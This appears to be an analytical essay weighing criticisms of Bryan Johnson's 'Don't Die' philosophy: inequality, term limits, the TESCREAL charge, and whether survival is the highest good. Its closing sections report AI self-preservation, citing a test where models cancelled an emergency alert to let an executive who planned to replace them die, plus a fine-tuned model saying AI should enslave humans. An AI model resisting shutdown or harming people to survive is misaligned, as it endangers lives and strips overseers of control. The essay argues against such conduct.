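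Stewart also objects to the $2 million a year Johnson spends on himself. She argues that poorer people have worse health in every country, and that spending so much on ever smaller gains for one rich man is clearly wrong. Gasda is more lenient. He finds Johnson's moral framework arguably narcissistic, but says that Johnson uses his own money, hurts nobody and will probably produce treatments that help others. Stewart's objection would apply equally to a yacht, which wouldn't give researchers any data. But Johnson claims to be working for everyone, which yacht owners don't usually do, and that claim invites a higher standard.

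### The Pope's warning

In a speech at a Catholic university in Chiclayo, Peru, on November 13, 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned against a "technocratic paradigm" that reduces reality to material data and treats efficiency as the supreme value (Leo XIV, 2026, *Apostolic Journey to Peru*). He also said that nobody should mistake scientific progress for "a privilege reserved for millionaires seeking immortality" while whole peoples suffer poverty and oppression (quoted in O’Connell, 2026, *Pope Leo at Catholic university in Peru*).

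Pope Leo named nobody, but Hale (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV Takes On Silicon Valley’s Immortality Dream in Chiclayo*, reasonably connects his remarks to Johnson. Hale also quotes the Pope as saying that a human limitation is "not a manufacturing defect" but the condition of human greatness. This objection is separate from the one about millionaires, because universal access would answer the complaint about privilege, but the Pope would still think Johnson had misunderstood what a human being is.

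### Enhanced and ordinary humans

People who fear an immortal elite assume that at least some of the treatments will work. If none do, Johnson's clients are paying a million dollars for better sleep and close medical care, and everyone else has lost nothing. The fear is therefore about a possible future, and better evidence for Johnson's methods would make it more serious.

One of the Bankless hosts described to Johnson a future in which some people stop ageing, put chips in their brains and edit their DNA, while the rest stay as they are. The enhanced would begin to look like gods on Mount Olympus, and the others would become a permanent underclass. *Reality Studies*' *"Don't Die"?* raises the worry that rich people who never die would hoard ever more of a finite planet's resources. Gasda imagines a division that depends partly on choice, between people who refuse enhancement and intend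 to die and people who intend to live.

Johnson told Bankless that the host's worry was legitimate, but he thought the host was assuming people would use tomorrow's tools to pursue power, wealth and status as they do today. He suggested that people could avoid the outcome the host feared if they made existence their highest value instead. His answer therefore depends on a moral conversion that hasn't happened. Meanwhile, he is distributing his own best care according to who can pay for it, which is the principle he hopes people will give up.

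His argument that costs will fall is more practical. Medicines often become cheap once their patents expire, so a pill that slowed ageing might reach most people eventually. A personal team of doctors is much harder to make cheap, unless AI can replace most of them, and Johnson says he wouldn't trust it to do that yet. A delay of 20 or 30 years would also matter more than with most inventions, because the people who got the treatment first would still be alive and could have used the time to become richer and more powerful.

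### Rulers and fortunes that never die

The other Bankless host took up this problem by citing the saying that science advances one funeral at a time. He asked Johnson to imagine a society still run by people from the 1600s, with the ideas they had then, and asked what would happen if Vladimir Putin never died.

Johnson called this a "societal engineering problem" and one of the easier ones. He said societies already use term limits and have always overthrown rulers who refused to leave. He also suggested rejuvenating old leaders, since a future treatment that resets adult cells might make an old person young and open-minded again.

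The host replied that such problems seem the hardest, because they require people with opposing interests to coordinate, and the other host added that they cause wars. Recent history supports their view. Russia and China both had presidential term limits, but Putin had his count of terms reset in 2020 and China abolished its limit in 2018. A term limit is hard to enforce against a ruler who controls the courts and the army, though at present even such a ruler eventually dies.

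Rejuvenation wouldn't solve this either. Leaders cling to old ideas partly because of age, but also because of their memories, their allies and what they stand to lose. A ruler with young cells would still have all three. Erasing his memories might make him more open-minded, but it is doubtful whether he would survive that as the same person, and survival is the aim of Don't Die.

The host then raised the possibility of Warren Buffett compounding his wealth for thousands of years. Johnson pointed out that the United States taxes large estates at death and suggested taxing living people's fortunes at regular intervals instead. If a fortune grew at 5% a year after inflation, a tax collected every 40 years would have to take about 86% each time to stop it growing. At a rate of 40%, $1 million left untouched for 200 years would still grow to about $1.3 billion, compared with about $17 billion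 untaxed. Apart from estate taxes, death also breaks up fortunes today because heirs divide and spend them.

Johnson's last reply was that he would rather have this problem than be dead. "If you're not dead, then you have the luxury of solving these other problems," he said. That is hard to dispute for an individual, but a society would need to pass term limits and wealth taxes before anyone had spent 200 years gathering the means to block them. Johnson himself doesn't seem to think people are good at this kind of planning. When Mills asked whether he was comfortable with a few AI executives deciding the world's fate, he answered that humans have always improvised: "We don't think ahead. We act at the very last moment."

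### The TESCREAL charge

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL, drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or outdo people at a wide range of tasks. They also trace these ideologies to eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, sometimes through forced sterilisation. A later, "liberal" version relies on genetic technology and leaves the choice to parents. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanists inherited the aim of improving the species. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

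One objection to the TESCREAL concept is that the seven groups disagree about important things, including whether anyone should build such an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community, expects it to kill everyone and wants its development stopped, while other people under the same label want it as soon as possible. Another objection is that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is sound. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed regression, the statistical method behind Johnson's epigenetic clocks. Gebru and Torres can fairly answer that the groups share members, funders and a picture of the future, and that people who disagree about speed may still have the same goal. But we can't infer what any one person believes from a shared network, so we have to judge whether the label fits Johnson by his own statements.

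| Ideology | Central idea | Johnson's stated views |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to overcome biological limits | Clear match |
| Extropianism | Oppose entropy with growth, intelligence and longer life | Close match on entropy and ageing |
| Singularitarianism | AI will soon surpass human understanding and transform life | Close match, though he won't predict the outcome |
| Cosmism | Defeat death, merge with machines, spread through space | Partial match, mostly on death |
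| Rationalism | Reason better by correcting one's biases | Weak match |
| Effective altruism | Do the most good possible with one's time and money | Weak match |
| Longtermism | Give great weight to the far future and everyone who may live in it | Partial match |

Cortés applied the concept to Johnson in early 2025, and her evidence is strongest on transhumanism. After his gene therapy in Honduras, he announced, half joking, "I am now, officially, a genetically-enhanced human." He has also said that we are "evolving into something new as a species". When a Bankless host told him he was struggling with "this whole transhumanist idea", Johnson didn't reject the word, and compared the host to a *Homo erectus* reluctant to become *Homo sapiens*.

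The resemblance to extropianism is nearly as strong, since Johnson calls entropy the only enemy a superintelligence would have. But the original extropians mostly trusted free markets, while Johnson is willing to tax fortunes periodically. Gasda says Johnson envisions an immortal species on many planets, which would bring him closer to cosmism, but space has little place in the four principles of Don't Die, one of which is to avoid destroying this planet.

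Johnson's link to rationalism is mainly personal. He told Bankless that Yudkowsky is a friend whose earnestness he appreciates, and that nobody knows whether Yudkowsky is right. Johnson tells people not to let the mind make decisions, whereas rationalists try to train it to make better ones. Effective altruists would struggle to justify spending $2 million a year on one healthy man.

Cortés also groups Johnson with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as vocal about the urgency of developing general AI. But the line she quotes from him, "We are giving birth to superintelligence", is a prediction, and on Bankless he was asking how to survive its arrival. Her harshest charge is that longevity-obsessed executives are building a future that "deliberately does not include most of us". Johnson's prices give some reason to worry about who will be included, but nothing she quotes from him shows that he means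 to leave people out. The passage about burning through the Earth's resources and leaving for Mars describes Musk's plans better than Johnson's.

Johnson's link to eugenics is weak. He altered his own adult body by choice, whereas eugenicists set out to decide which people should be born. His enthusiasm for rewriting the genetic code could lead to liberal eugenics if wealthy parents began to buy genetic advantages for their children, but showing this would require an argument about inheritance and access, which Huxley's career doesn't provide.

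His partial agreement with longtermism may matter more in practice. Cortés quotes longtermists who would set aside all the effects of an action in its first 100 or even 1,000 years. Johnson has not gone nearly so far, and he bases his argument on the fact that people alive now don't want to die today. But he ranks the survival of the species above every other problem, and when the hosts raised inequality, he told them people could deal with it afterwards.

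## Is survival an adequate goal for people and for AI?

Johnson can justify putting off work on inequality only if survival should come first. His argument that it should starts from the wish not to die right now. "Every single human wants that," he told Bankless.

The wish to survive is almost universal, but some people with terminal illnesses ask for help to die. Johnson adds that all life on Earth has the same instinct. But Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and die soon afterwards, and a worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a person. Animals evolve to leave descendants, which often, but not always, means living longer.

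Even if Johnson is right that everyone wants to stay alive, it doesn't follow that survival is the highest good. Everyone also wants to keep breathing right now, and someone who can't breathe will drop everything else until they can, but nobody concludes that breathing is the highest good. Being alive matters enormously because every other good in a person's life depends on it, but those other goods may be what makes life worth having. When a host asked Johnson why he didn't want to die, he gave that kind of reason himself, saying that he had cool things going on the next day and fun plans for the weekend.

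### Thriving instead of surviving

*Don't Die Can Be Good But Thriving Is Always Better* (Cannon, 2025) builds on this point to propose thriving as an alternative goal. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, has known Johnson for a long time and tells readers who want a reason to hate Johnson to go away. He was responding to an email from Johnson that called Don't Die "the universal game", of which religion, business and politics are all forms. Cannon agrees that people must usually survive to pursue their goals. But he argues that people who chose to die for a goal, such as a parent saving a child or a soldier defending a country, must have been playing some other game.

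Johnson's philosophy can accommodate part of this. On Bankless, he described Don't Die as an "ultimate sacrifice" for the success of the species, and a parent who dies saving two children leaves more people alive. A hunger striker who dies for the right to vote is harder to accommodate, because the vote may save no lives. Even the parent's case is awkward, because "Don't die individually" is the first of Johnson's principles, and he gave the hosts no rule for when the others should take priority over it.

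Cannon also argues that some things are worse than death. His father died at 47 of his third cancer, and Cannon thinks prolonging his father's suffering would have been worse. Johnson says we can't imagine how good existence might become. Cannon replies that we can't imagine how bad it might become either, so our ignorance of the future is a poor reason to stay alive whatever the circumstances.

The best reply is that death is permanent while suffering may end, so a living person still has options. That is often a good reason to stay alive, but not for a man in the last stage of cancer or for people whose captors could keep them alive indefinitely.

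Cannon's own proposal also has a weakness. He says that "all of the points come from thriving" and defines thriving as achieving one's final goals, which makes his claim true almost by definition. The definition is also hard to reconcile with one of his examples of a fate worse than death, the people in the novel *Ringworld* who are addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain. They get what they crave, so if their lives are still terrible, some goals must not be worth achieving, and the definition doesn't help us tell which. Johnson could fairly reply that this is the question he thinks nobody can answer yet.

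### A safe room

Suppose medicine has ended ageing, and people die only from accidents, violence and infections. A woman could live alone in a sealed room, with perfect food and no visitors, at a 0.1% risk of death each year, or live freely, with friends, work and travel, at a 0.2% risk. In the room, she would have about a 90% chance of being alive in 100 years and would live another 1,000 years on average. Outside, she would have about an 82% chance and would live another 500 years on average.

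If existence is strictly the highest virtue, she has to choose the room as long as the risk stays below 0.2%, even if its owner takes away her books and dims the lights.

Johnson might tell her to secure her survival first and then decide what to do with it, which is the order he recommends for a superintelligence. But her risk would never reach zero. A thicker door might bring it down to 0.09%, and better air filters to 0.08%, and she would always have something more to do before she could leave. Johnson came close to accepting this on Bankless, where he said "That's right" when a host suggested that entropy wins in the end and that humanity's purpose in Don't Die must be to fight it for as long as possible.

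He could also reply that the woman is too attached to freedom. He told the hosts that freedom is the moral philosophy of 2025 and that earlier societies were not built on it. More broadly, he attributes unease about Don't Die to inherited moral scripts. He may well be right about the source, but explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is wrong. Most of us were taught as children that slavery is wrong, just as we were taught our multiplication tables, and both lessons are correct.

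The same explanation would count equally against Don't Die. People also inherit the wish to live, and "existence is the highest virtue" isn't true in the way that physics is either. Johnson needs a reason to keep this one script while suspending the rest. He doesn't give one by calling doubters "death defenders" or by warning followers in an email that it takes "about two hours of intense conversation" just to begin to understand him.

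A weaker reading of Don't Die avoids the sealed room. In 2023, after listing his four principles, Johnson said that "Nothing else matters" (Fortune, 2023). Two years later, on Bankless, he said more mildly that he wanted a framework in which "intelligence thrives together", which is close to Cannon's position. On this reading, people should stop giving up their lives for little in return, reduce serious risks to a tolerable level, and then get on with living.

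The woman could then accept an extra 0.1% risk for the sake of her friends. But to decide how much risk is tolerable, she has to weigh survival against friendship and freedom. That makes existence one very important good among several, and Johnson could no longer call it the highest.

### Is it selfish?

One of the Bankless hosts said that he wanted humanity to continue and his children to prosper, but that trying to avoid his own death felt greedy. Johnson answered that nobody can achieve Don't Die alone. He said that people copy those around them, and recalled reading that the best way to teach his young son to swim was to show him a video of a friend swimming. By the end of the interview, the host had warmed to the idea because he now took it to mean "don't die for us".

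That is a good answer about motives, since a man who wants everyone to live isn't selfish for including himself. But the answer doesn't settle whether the result would be good if everyone succeeded, and the host had also worried about making room for the next generation.

Among other objections, Rebecca Rogers (2024), in *Don't "Don't Die"*, written for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, asks where people would live if nobody died and what they would use up. About 130 million babies are born each year. If births continued at that rate and nobody died, a population of just over 8 billion would double in a little more than 60 years. People could have fewer children, but that would mean fewer new people, whose ideas Rogers thinks a society needs. "Don't die" is therefore in tension with either "don't destroy the planet" or the interests of the young.

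Rogers also expects immortals to get bored. She takes this from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued in the 1970s that our "categorical desires", the projects that give us a reason to go on living, would eventually run out. Johnson replies that tomorrow always has something interesting in it. Neither can know, because nobody has lived for 300 years. Johnson once described his goal as making death optional. If it were, a person who did run out of projects could choose to stop living.

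She argues against living forever but thinks longer and healthier lives are a worthy aim. Johnson told Bankless that he wasn't pursuing immortality, and her objections mostly don't apply to that position. They do apply to his promise of immortality by 2039.

### The Don't Die religion

In May 2025 Johnson told Jessica Hamzelou of MIT Technology Review about the religion he was founding. BroBible's *Tech Multimillionaire Who Is Trying To Live Forever Is Starting His Own* quotes him as saying, "We're playing with the idea that the body is God." Groups of eight to twelve people would meet weekly, in a format borrowed partly from Alcoholics Anonymous. Religion Watch adds that meetings would include opening rituals, mantras and a session in which people apologise to their bodies for harming them. Johnson considers the religion compatible with existing ones.

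Some religious and conservative writers object to Don't Die. Salvo's *Chasing Immortality* calls it a pseudo-religion. The American Spectator's *Don't Drink the Kool-Aid* complains that Johnson offers transcendence through sleep hygiene and vegan diets in place of prayer, and measures virtue by resting heart rate. The name-calling settles little, but the two sides do disagree about whether anything matters more than staying alive. Johnson counts heaven as an early version of Don't Die. Christians do hope for life after death, but they also honour martyrs who could have lived by renouncing their faith.

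Johnson may also rank another goal above survival. Wisdom of Crowds quotes an interview in which he listed five levels of ambition, with "don't die" fourth and "become god" fifth.

### Whose survival should an AI protect?

AI developers have to choose a system's values and then get the system to adopt them. When Hamzelou asked Johnson how he would ensure that AI protected human life, he spoke mainly about which values to choose. He said communities of AIs could learn to resolve conflicts in ways that "do not end in the death of a human", or of an AI or the planet.

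Developers following this rule would be stuck whenever one being's survival threatened another's. Suppose an AI managing a hospital's drug supply starts making dangerous decisions and the engineers want to delete it. If deletion counts as death, the rule forbids it. Johnson could answer that switching off a program isn't death as long as someone keeps the files and can restart it, which would remove much of the conflict. Retraining is a harder case, because the system keeps running with different values. Johnson would much rather stay as he is, and an AI with the same preference would have a reason to resist correction.

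AI systems may resist being shut down even if nobody teaches them to value their own existence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead, so almost any goal gives a machine some reason to stay switched on. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested leading models in invented office scenarios. In the most extreme one, which Anthropic deliberately made contrived, a fictional executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the AI could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Developers need to weaken this tendency toward self-preservation, and telling an AI system that its own survival is sacred would strengthen it.

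Anthropic took the opposite approach when choosing values for its Claude models. The constitution it published for them in January 2026 asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut them down. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. Johnson could adopt the same position by dropping "or an AI" from his rule, but he would then have to give up some of the symmetry he finds so attractive, in which people and machines fight entropy side by side.

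### Alive but no longer in charge

Even a survival rule that covered only people would miss some of the worst outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The second part covers futures in which people survive, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow.

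*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over their institutions even if no AI rebels or kills anyone. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. This dependence gives ordinary people some influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions can prosper with little regard for what people want, and people may lose the means to change them back.

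Neither work is about Johnson, but both bear on his advice to survive first and solve other problems afterwards. People could be well fed and live to 200, yet be unable to solve those problems because they had lost all influence. Johnson told Bankless, without much alarm, that autonomous systems might come to run more of society and leave humans with less power. If survival matters because it lets us keep asking what is worth wanting, as he argues, then people also need enough power to act on the answers.

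The strongest defence of Don't Die is that it works as a minimum requirement. Catholics, socialists and libertarians won't agree on a full account of the good life in time to give it to a superintelligence, but nearly all of them would agree that a superintelligence shouldn't wipe out humanity. A minimum doesn't need to cover everything that matters, and developers could add protections for freedom and self-government. The sealed room objection doesn't apply to this version, because a ban on killing people doesn't require anyone to make them as safe as possible. Johnson's humility about the future supports treating survival as a minimum much better than it supports treating it as the highest virtue.

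### Teaching by example

People could agree on such a minimum and still fail to get an AI to respect it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, makes this complaint about the Hamzelou interview in *Technology Review jumps the shark*. He found no discussion in the interview of how a new religion would do anything substantial against dangerous AI. He asked whether an NFT, a kind of digital collectible, would save us when AI goes rogue. He also thought that a man who had handed his own life over to an algorithm was a poor choice to lead the resistance.

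Johnson told Hamzelou that he was "talking to a lot of AI researchers about this". That is sensible, but it isn't yet a plan. He also answers that people should set an example for AI.

This argument has some merit, because examples can influence what a model becomes. Language models first learn from huge amounts of text, most of it written by people, and developers then shape their behaviour with further training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding documents in which AI systems behaved well cut the models' scores on a test of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI made the scores worse. Further training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

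But these documents were about AI, and the researchers had written them for the purpose and added them in bulk. A million people going to bed on time would add almost nothing to a model's training text. Johnson might do more good through his contacts. Mills reports that Johnson is in group chats with some AI chief executives, who can decide what their companies' models learn from.

Models can also learn unexpected things from examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The code was equally unsafe in both sets, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent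 intention behind it.

A model trained on the lives of Don't Die's followers might learn to care for human life, but it might just as easily learn that an intelligent being should put its own survival above everything else, which Johnson says they are practising. To teach an AI to put people first, developers would need examples of AI systems that accept being shut down when people decide it is necessary, and "don't die individually" is close to the opposite lesson.
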